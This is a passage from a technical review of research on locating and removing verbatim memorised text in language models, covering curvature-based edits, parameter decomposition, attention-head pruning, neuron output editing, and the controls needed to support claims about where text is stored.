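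3. Approximate the part of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) that belongs to $W$ by $G\otimes A$. This is the Kronecker product, which contains every entry of $G$ multiplied by every entry of $A$.
4. Find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ and $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. The estimated curvature along the direction $u_iv_j^\top$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
5. Write the matrix in these coordinates, as $W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$ with $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
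6. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total. Set the other coefficients to zero and convert the matrix back.

This way of estimating curvature, called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), makes the calculation possible for large matrices. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its full Hessian block would have about $2\times10^{15}$ entries, whereas $A$ and $G$ together have about 137 million.

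Step 5 only re-expresses the matrix and has no effect on the model. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* makes the same point, explaining that "decompose" here means using a different basis. The new basis helps with the problem of joint effects, because the approximate Hessian has no off-diagonal entries in it. The predicted second-order rise in average loss from deleting a set of pairs is

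$$\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\in S}C_{ij}^2\,\lambda_i\mu_j$$

so the predicted costs add up. This is the Optimal Brain Damage score in different coordinates. Merullo and colleagues rank pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ alone, however, so a low-curvature pair goes even if its coefficient is large.

### Why memorised directions look flat on average

Deleting the flattest directions to remove memorised text seems to conflict with earlier research, which associates memorised examples with sharp curvature because a small change can make the model fail on an example it has only memorised. Merullo and colleagues argue that each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, while many examples share the directions that support general abilities.

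Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each has a curvature of 50 along a private direction and a curvature of 1 along a direction shared by all of them. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.05 and the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, so the ordering reverses. Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling out, but the curvatures in this estimate are never negative and so cannot cancel.

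The evidence about individual examples comes from measuring how the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy average this curvature around each training image over the course of training and find that it tracks memorisation well. Merullo and colleagues consider the difference between the two measurements unimportant for their argument. It may matter for a finished language model, though, because high confidence in a memorised token tends to flatten the loss with respect to the weights. A memorised passage could therefore contribute little curvature even in its own direction, which would also put its directions near the bottom of the ranking.

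Memorised text relies more on the flatter directions than other text does. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly the two kinds of text activated different parts of the curvature basis in OLMo-2 7B. At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 22, the flattest 50% of directions had 23.1% higher activation on memorised text, while the sharpest 10% had 26% higher activation on the other text. The bands in between followed the expected order, but singular vectors did not.

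These ratios are averages, and the differences are modest. Memorised and ordinary text clearly use many of the same directions. The ratios also reflect only the activations entering the matrix, so they don't measure whether a direction affects the output.

### Suppressing recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues tested the effect of deletion by editing two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature in each matrix. They compared the result with deleting the smallest singular values in layer 21 and with BalancedSubnet, the learned mask over single weights.

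They used two sets of memorised text. The first contained 1,000 sequences from the model's training data. They used half of these to train BalancedSubnet and choose the settings of the curvature edit, and held back the rest for testing. The second set contained 512 historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The near-match columns also count continuations that match the original after edits to at most a quarter of the tokens.

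| Method | Training text, exact | Training text, near | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit did slightly better than BalancedSubnet on held-back training text and much better on quotations. It also raised perplexity a little less, by 20% compared with 24%. The abstract's claim of lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds only for the 7B model. In the 1B model, perplexity was 26.5 after the curvature edit and 25.4 after BalancedSubnet. Even in the 7B model, BalancedSubnet changed the order of the most likely next tokens less than the curvature edit did.

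The quotations are an odd test of which method is better, because BalancedSubnet aims to remove only the passages in its training set, and the quotations were not among them. The main text treats forgetting them as a success, while the appendix says that the set tests whether methods "preserve non-target knowledge", and BalancedSubnet did better by that standard. A developer who wants to stop recitation in general should prefer the curvature edit, but someone who wants to delete one copyrighted chapter may not want the model to forget famous speeches too.

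The results are good evidence for editing directions, but fairly weak evidence that the directions have to come from curvature. In the 7B model, SVD was slightly better than the curvature edit on training text and perplexity, and only slightly worse on exact quotations. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, where 27.7% of quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues noticed odd or incoherent text in a couple of the SVD samples.

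BalancedSubnet needs a list of memorised passages, but the curvature basis can be computed without one. But Merullo and colleagues did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so their full procedure involved some supervision.

After the curvature edit, the 7B model could still recite some famous text. It continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Given the opening of *Harry Potter*, it wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", which an exact-match test would count as a successful deletion because of the added word "London".

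The separation is clearer in the image experiments. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on a dataset in which 10% of the images had random wrong labels. Editing its first and last feed-forward layers reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited model gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. With SVD, the model gave the true label for 58.9% of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on new images was 67.8%.

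### What else the flat directions support

Perplexity hides a large loss in particular skills. The table gives benchmark scores out of 100 for the 7B model.

| Task | Unedited | BalancedSubnet | Curvature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 61.0 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 27.2 | 11.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 77.9 | 59.8 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 76.6 | 64.8 |
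| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 75.6 | 81.2 |

The edit badly damaged arithmetic and closed-book recall, where the model has to answer from its weights. It did much less harm when the answer was in the prompt, and one kind of logical reasoning improved. In one maths problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

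Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on relations such as a company's chief executive, but hardly changed on common ones such as a country's largest city. One would expect this from a method that averages curvature over ordinary text, because it gives rarely used directions a low rank regardless of their function.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation may need specialised directions, but their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Collecting curvature on text with more arithmetic should raise the rank of the directions used for arithmetic and protect them, though it might also protect some memorised text.

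The damage also matters for methods that use flat directions to preserve a model's general abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions when adding new information, and *CurvDelta* (2026) uses a similar restriction for learning and unlearning. If every retained direction in a matrix has a curvature of at most $\kappa$, *CurvDelta* bounds the quadratic loss from a change $\Delta W$ by $\frac12\kappa\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. A bound on average loss gives some assurance about common abilities, but the OLMo-2 results suggest that it may offer little protection to arithmetic or rare facts unless the text used to estimate curvature contains enough of them.

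### The independence assumptions that remain

K-FAC accounts for interactions between weights in the same matrix, but not between weights in different matrices. Merullo and colleagues calculate each matrix's basis separately and then edit six matrices together. In OLMo-2, each feed-forward neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, using weights from a different matrix for each, then applies a nonlinear function to one sum and multiplies the results. Merullo and colleagues edit both matrices. Halving both factors leaves a quarter of the product, so the combined effect of the edits depends on an interaction that the separate estimates omit. *CurvDelta* also uses one block of the Hessian per matrix, so it omits interactions between matrices too.

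K-FAC also assumes that the activations entering a matrix are independent of the gradients coming back to its outputs. At one position, the gradient for the whole matrix is $ga^\top$, so the exact calculation averages products of four numbers. K-FAC replaces that average with a product of two simpler ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i\,g_k\,a_j\,a_l]\approx\mathbb{E}[g_i\,g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_l]$$

Suppose half of the text has $a=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,0)$, and the other half has $a=(0,1)$ and $g=(0,1)$. The true curvature is ½ for each of the two weights that link matching positions and 0 for the other two. But both $A$ and $G$ are half the identity matrix, so K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature of ¼. The total is still correct, but K-FAC loses the information about which inputs occur with which outputs.

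This error is particularly relevant to memorised text because reciting a passage depends on linking a specific context to a specific next token, and K-FAC averages over the two ends of that link separately. K-FAC also leaves out interactions between different positions in the same text. The method may work despite these errors because it removes rarely used directions in bulk and doesn't need to identify any particular passage.

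### Learning the directions

K-FAC limits the directions to combinations of two sets of perpendicular patterns, and the edit applies the same selection to every text. Parameter decomposition instead learns a collection of directions and identifies which ones the model needs for each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an attribution-based version at Apollo Research in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that a single vector in weight space could represent the fact that the sky is blue, even if the model stores that fact across many neurons and layers.

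The method splits all the model's weights $\theta$ into components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as large as the model itself. It trains them towards three goals:

- the components add up to the original weights;
- only a few of them are necessary to reproduce the output for any one input;
- each component is simple, with few independent directions spread over few layers.

For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes by multiplying the gradients of the model's outputs by the component's entries. This is the first-order score applied to a direction instead of a single weight. The method then runs the model using only the highest-scoring components and trains those components to reproduce the original output. The user sets the average number of components kept per input.

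Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they already knew. One compressed five inputs into two numbers and reconstructed them, which is possible if few inputs are active at once. SVD can split its two-by-five matrix into at most two pieces, but the method found five components, one for each input. They pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. The other two kinds of network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, either in one layer or split between two. The method recovered a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function.

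Three problems kept the method from being used on larger models. It stores many components, each as large as the model, which takes too much memory. Its results depend heavily on the number of components kept, which nobody would know in advance for a language model. And it still chooses components using gradients, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge are a first-order approximation and are unreliable when small. A wrong score has a lasting effect because the method then trains the wrong component.

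### Random joint ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient scores with actual ablations. Their method splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. A small trained network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent $c$ on each input $x$. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number

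$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c$$

with $r_c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from off to fully on. Training makes the randomly weakened model match the original output, while a penalty $\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$ pushes every importance towards zero.

A subcomponent can therefore have low importance only if weakening it is harmless alongside many different combinations of other weakened subcomponents. If two subcomponents cancel exactly, removing only one changes the model's output, while removing both does not. Random ablation will often weaken them by different amounts, so both must receive high importance during training.

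Joint ablation detects that a pair of backups matters, but the division of credit between them is still ambiguous because it depends on the penalty. In the earlier example, the output was $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$. The output stays at 1 under every permitted ablation as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. If $p$ is below 1, the penalty is lowest when one backup has an importance of 1 and the other 0. If $p$ is above 1, it is lowest when each has an importance of ½.

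Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on all the earlier toy models and some harder ones, including a three-layer version. It recovered the expected directions with less tuning and almost no shrinkage. The two methods gave different results for one matrix in the 100-function network. Braun and colleagues had divided it into 100 components, but random ablation indicated that the model used the whole matrix for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the earlier result to a poorly chosen number of active components. Their own results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting point. They suggested studying memorisation in future work but did not attempt it.

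### Has anyone decomposed memorised text?

Later studies have moved from toy networks to language models but have not tested verbatim recitation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied random ablation to GPT-2 using two sentences, including one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball. This tests recall of a fact, which is related to memorisation, but the model has to supply only the last word.

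Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use and about 205 were active at each token. Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combination of subcomponents, so the method also uses gradient ascent to search for ablations that do as much damage as possible. In a post introducing the paper, the researchers say that this adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the subcomponents that cause an output, and that this casts doubt on the results of other methods.

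The decomposition is not fully robust either. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. They studied how the model chooses pronouns and closes brackets, and manually edited its predictions about emotions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also aims to make decomposition scale. It includes tests with repeated sequences of random tokens, but these concern copying from the prompt, not from training data.

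As of October 2026, nobody appears to have used these methods to locate verbatim memorised text. Parameter decomposition may be poorly suited to finding it. The decomposition of the 67-million-weight model leaves a small remainder in each matrix, which training treats as unnecessary for every input. Removing this remainder raises the average loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. But if a passage makes up a tiny fraction of the test text, the model could lose the ability to recite it with no noticeable change in that average. Before using such a decomposition to locate a passage, a researcher would need to check that the model can still recite it without the remainder.

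## What deleting the located weights does and does not show

Suppose researchers rank a model's weights, set the top few thousand to zero and find that the model no longer recites a passage. This shows only that, with those weights at zero, the model doesn't produce the exact text from that prompt under that decoding method. It doesn't show that those weights stored the passage. They may only have triggered the recall, or the exact match may have been easy to break. The model may still be able to produce the text in another way, and the weights may also do many other things.

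### How easily an exact match breaks

If an ablation leaves each token correct with probability $q$, and errors are independent, a match of $T$ tokens survives with probability $q^T$:

| Accuracy per token | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

An ablation that makes the model get one token in ten wrong therefore eliminates about 97% of 32-token matches, even though the model still gets most of each passage right. Slight general damage can look like precise deletion, which is one reason to be cautious about the Pythia ablations described earlier.

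Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, suppressed recitation without looking for memorised text at all. They put an on/off gate on every attention head and trained the gates to switch off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training used no memorised passages. They then compared the result with removing the same number of heads at random. The table gives the number of 32-extractable passages, with perplexity on WikiText in brackets:

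| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Gated pruning | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 (10.1) | 473 (9.2) | 330 (146.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 (7.6) | 2,875 (7.3) | 4,326 (18.3) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 (6.9) | 3,500 (6.7) | 4,751 (17.2) |

Training the gates on a different benchmark, LAMBADA, selected a different, smaller set of heads, and removing them also cut recitation by more than half. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. But a per-token accuracy of only 93–95% would produce the same recitation counts if errors were independent. The perplexities don't rule this out, because the gates were trained to preserve performance on Wikipedia text and the study reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. The curvature edit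 described earlier also suppressed passages that nobody had selected for deletion.

The assumption that errors are independent is clearly too simple. Independent errors would do the most harm to the longest matches, but in GPT-2 XL, 23% of 50-token matches survived the pruning, compared with 9% of 32-token matches and 6% of 16-token matches. The longer tests also use longer prompts and probably select more thoroughly memorised passages. The calculation shows how little damage is enough to end a match, but it can't predict how many matches a given ablation will end.

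The best reply is that memorised text should be unusually hard to disrupt. In the intact Pythia-2.8B, the gap between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens averaged 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. If an ablation shifted each gap by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 5.3, it would change the model's choice for 5% of tokens with a gap of 8.79, but for 35% of tokens with a gap of 2.01. General damage large enough to end most recitation should therefore be obvious in ordinary text. Stoehr and colleagues' results fit this argument, since retraining random weights changed ordinary continuations more than memorised ones. However, some memorised tokens have smaller gaps than the average, and changing one token is enough to end an exact match.

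After pruning, the average gap in Pythia-2.8B fell to 3.60 on memorised text and fell less, to 1.86, on other text. Part of the larger fall may be a result of the failed recitation rather than its cause, because the average covers all the tokens the model generates. Once the pruned model departs from a memorised passage, it is writing ordinary text, where gaps are small anyway. Supplying the true earlier tokens at each step would remove this ambiguity.

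Two further controls would help separate the explanations. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose the first, which is to compare memorised passages with non-memorised text that is equally predictable. If pruning disrupts both equally, it has weakened confident predictions in general. The second is to train gates that remove the same number of heads at the same WikiText loss but preserve recitation. If such gates exist, the loss of recitation depends on which heads are removed, not only on how many.

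The random baseline isn't an adequate control because it matches the number of heads removed but not the damage to the model. A model with a perplexity of 147 will reproduce very little memorised text, even if that text is still stored in its weights. The baseline also seems to contain a mistake, because the random counts for GPT-2 XL are identical for removing 729 heads and removing 558.

### A trigger or a store

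To recite a passage, a model has to recognise the opening and turn that recognition into particular words. Breaking either step stops the recitation, just as setting either weight to zero made the output zero in the earlier example, where the output was the product $ab$. We therefore can't tell from zeroing alone whether a component triggers the recall or holds the text.

Boglioni and colleagues built models in which they confined invented personal details to selected weights, none of them in the last two blocks. They then trained those two blocks on other invented people so that the models would answer questions in the right format. Damaging the last two blocks would probably stop a model from giving out a phone number, even though learning the number never changed those blocks. The group also points out that using an attribution method to define the correct location is circular, because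 a localisation method's score then measures only its agreement with the attribution method.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied the distinction by building pairs of models. They continued training a Pythia checkpoint twice on nearly identical data, inserting new passages at regular intervals in only one run. They used the model from the other run as a control, to estimate what the first model would have been like without the passages.

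In one experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at a single prompt token and layer with the state from random text, then checked whether the next recited token changed. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt's state as the recitation went on, whereas every token should have depended on it if it encoded the whole passage. Many depended instead on nearby structure, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The researchers concluded from this that the model memorises only some of the tokens and fills in the rest. The experiment may understate the prompt's role, because when one prompt token's state is replaced, another could supply the same information.

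They also copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model, using models with 160 million weights. Copying the final layer's state made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but copying states from any one place almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row. For each layer, they then measured how often the control model gave the right token in three conditions: with the layer's output copied ($p_{\text{out}}$), with only its input copied ($p_{\text{in}}$), and with neither ($p_{\text{none}}$). The comparison gives a ratio:

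$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

When only the input is copied, the control model's own weights process it. A ratio near 1 means those weights work just as well, so the layer didn't need to learn anything about the passage. A ratio near 0 means the result depends on how the layer's weights changed while the model learned the passage. Most attention and feed-forward layers scored above 0.5. The ratio was lowest, at around 0.3, for the feed-forward layers in blocks 1 and 3 and the attention layers in blocks 1 and 4, so these layers are the most likely to hold passage-specific information.

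This is good evidence that recitation relies heavily on general mechanisms, at least for single tokens in a small model, but weaker evidence against localisation. One model recites the passages and a nearly identical model does not, so the difference between their weights must account for the passages. It is uncertain whether most of that difference lies in a small, separate set of weights, and the low ratios in a few early layers leave this possible.

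*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly distinguishes the feed-forward layers that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. It hypothesises that editing the lookup layers is more robust than editing the later components, because someone might find another way to extract knowledge that remains in the model's internal state.

### Other routes to the same text

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate immediately, without any retraining. It also finds that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token, which alone could hide part of a component's contribution. Suppose earlier layers give a token a score of 8 and a late layer always halves it to 4. If a component that supplied 4 of the original 8 is deleted, the late layer halves the remaining 4 to 2. The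 final score falls by only 2, half of what the component supplied. The study concerned factual recall, so the size of these effects on memorised passages is unknown.

Such compensation makes important components look unimportant. The opposite mistake is to treat a passage as gone because the model no longer recites it from its original opening. Huang and colleagues checked for this in GPT-Neo 125M, using 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. For each passage, they wrote about 1,000 altered prompts. Some started later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens recited after three methods of removal. For the altered prompts, the average is based on the longest match that any of them produced for each passage.

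| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to raise the passage's loss | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| The same, changing only selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the two retraining methods, the altered prompts raised the share of passages the model could recite in full from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was more robust to the altered prompts, but the pruned model often responded to them with repetitive text, which suggests that pruning had damaged it more generally.

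The best of 1,000 attempts naturally beats a single attempt, and some of the shifted prompts contain part of the answer. Running the same prompts on a control model that never saw the passages would show how much of the increase is guesswork. But guesswork is unlikely to explain so many exact 50-token recitations.

A passage can also return when only the decoding changes. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* compares two methods that rewrite what selected neurons add to a layer's output, on 634 passages that OLMo 7B reproduces closely. Under greedy decoding, an earlier method called REVS left 12.6% of the passages recoverable, and the new one left 14.5% when limited to five changes per passage. With 21 outputs per passage, including beam search and random sampling, the figures rose to 32.0% for REVS and 24.5% for the new method, reversing their order.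 On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the number of outputs to 76 raised the figures again, from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for the new method.

These results don't prove that the remaining text is stored outside the edited weights, since an incomplete edit can leave some of it in them. The best evidence for localisation is that Boglioni and colleagues' simple method resisted recovery attacks when they restricted it to the correct weights. A deletion that holds up under a wide range of prompts and decoding methods supports the claimed location, though a sufficiently damaged model would pass the same tests.

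### Neurons that do more than one job

Zeroing a neuron removes all of its effects, which may be one reason why deleting one postal address in Chang and colleagues' benchmark also damaged other addresses. Output Vector Editing is designed to avoid this by changing what a neuron adds for one token while keeping its other effects as close as possible to the original.

The method leaves a neuron's activation $a$ alone and changes its output vector $v$. Let $u_t$ be the vector that converts the model's internal state into a raw score for token $t$, and let $W_U$ be the matrix containing these vectors for all tokens. To change $u_t^\top v$ by $\delta$ with the least total squared disturbance to the scores, the method uses

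$$\Delta v=\delta\,(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t$$

The edit achieves only a fraction of the requested change, $c_t=u_t^\top(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t$, because OLMo 7B has about 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions. These fractions add up to 4,096 across all tokens, so they average about 0.08. To compensate, the method's target is an effect opposite to the neuron's original effect on the token and twenty times as strong. A positive contribution is then multiplied by $1-21c_t$, which is about −0.7 for an average token. Zeroing would multiply it by 0, so the edit usually goes further than removal and makes the neuron suppress the token.

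The paper compares the two interventions on the same neurons, and also applies the edit to random neurons from the same layers. The figures are the share of passages still recoverable with 21 outputs:

| Edits aimed at | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons rewritten | Random neurons rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position in the passage | 86.9% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| Several positions, at most five edits | 71.9% | 24.5% | 100% |

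If the model stored these passages only in the selected neurons, zeroing those neurons should have removed the text. Most passages survived, so the edit probably succeeds largely by adding a signal that opposes the target token. The selection rule also accepts neurons whose output vectors strongly lower the token's score, whatever the sign of their activation, so some of them may have been suppressing the passage.

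The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that the chosen ones store the text. A random neuron may be almost inactive on the passage, in which case rewriting its output vector has almost no effect. Random neurons with similar activations would be a fairer comparison.

A passage could still be localised even if its neurons are shared. It could depend on one direction within several of them, and then zeroing the neurons would be too crude a test. But the edits also affected text outside the passage. With five edits per passage, the method damaged 19.3% of the model's correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts, compared with 4.1% for REVS. Accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 points, so these benchmarks largely failed to detect the damage.

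Combining edits that seem harmless individually can also damage the model badly. Keeping the edits for 50 passages raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. Keeping the edits for 100 raised it by 52.9 on average, with increases from 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order of the edits. The method's advantage in suppression also did not extend to three other models, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

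### Why a successful edit does not confirm a location

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores information by editing the model there and showing that its behaviour changes as expected. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact with Causal Tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original internal state at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to edit one feed-forward matrix at a time so that the model would give a false answer.

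Tracing did not identify the best place to edit, since facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

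ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. On their interpretation, tracing measures where information passes through the model, which can differ from where an edit can change the output. The success or failure of an edit would then neither confirm nor refute the tracing result.

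Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where strong-looking evidence for a location disappeared once the edits were optimised. They used a standard method to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed most closely linked to truthful answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. But when they optimised the edit separately for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the selected one, and about as well as retraining across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads individually, five were each enough on their own.

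This result makes the random control for Output Vector Editing less convincing, because that study applied one fixed rule everywhere instead of optimising the edit for the random neurons. Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch studied short facts or general behaviour rather than long passages, but deletion may well be even more prone to the problem, because changing a fact requires a particular answer, whereas any wrong token ends an exact recitation. Zeroing is a stricter test than an optimised edit, as it was for retraining, though it can still break a part of the model that the recitation uses but that does not store the text.

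### Upper layers or lower layers

The same caution applies to the conflicting reports about upper and lower layers mentioned earlier. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed attention in one layer at a time, in GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. They made each position attend only to itself, so the layer still transformed the information there but brought in nothing from earlier positions. Bypassing attention in a layer from the last quarter of the model sharply reduced recitation and had little effect on benchmark scores. They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

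Their other results support this conclusion less well. Bypassing attention in an early layer also nearly eliminated recitation, but the model stopped producing coherent text. When they bypassed a quarter of the layers together, exact recitation fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose. The last quarter stood out because bypassing it did the least harm to everything else. This makes late attention a good place to interrupt recitation, but it doesn't show that the text is stored there. The effect of bypassing a single layer was also weaker in larger models.

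Menta and colleagues support their account with an upper bound on how far a bypass can move the model's internal state, and argue that the change can grow as it passes through later layers. But the bound gives only the largest possible change, and it relies on the approximation that the feed-forward layers are linear.

The evidence for the lower layers comes from different measurements. Stoehr and colleagues measured gradients, and Eichin and colleagues measured how sensitive a passage's loss was to updates during training. Huang and colleagues used a ratio to estimate how much a layer's own weights changed in ways that matter for a passage. Menta and colleagues measured whether recitation still needs information from earlier tokens at a given depth. All four findings could be true if the lower layers hold much of what is specific to a passage and attention in the upper layers is still needed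 to turn it into the next token. Researchers could test this by applying all the interventions to the same passages in one model and comparing the rise in each passage's loss with the rise for ordinary text that the model predicts equally well.

### Controls for a claim about location

Different claims about a deletion need different controls:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These weights matter to the passage | Deleting them raises the passage's loss more than deleting random weights matched for layer, size and activity |
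| The deletion is specific | Related passages, other uses of the same tokens and equally predictable ordinary text are almost unaffected |
| The model can no longer produce the passage | Altered prompts and repeated sampling yield no more near matches than they do from a model that never saw it |
| These weights hold the text | Moving them between models moves the ability to recite it |

The last of these is the hardest to establish, but researchers could test it directly with pairs of models like those of Huang and colleagues. They would choose the weights in the model that recites the passage, then copy their values into the control model. If the control model began to recite the passage, those weights would be sufficient when combined with what both models already share. In the reverse test, they would give the same weights in the reciting model their values from the control model. The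 passage should disappear and ordinary text should be almost unaffected, because the replacement values come from a model that works normally, which is not the case when weights are set to zero.

The transplant could fail even if the ranking is good, because the two models' other weights also diverge during training. Before relying on it, researchers could try it on models with planted information, such as those of Boglioni and colleagues, where the right answer doesn't depend on another attribution method. They should also choose the weights using one set of prompts and test them on another, so that the weights aren't chosen just for their effect on the weakest token in a particular continuation.
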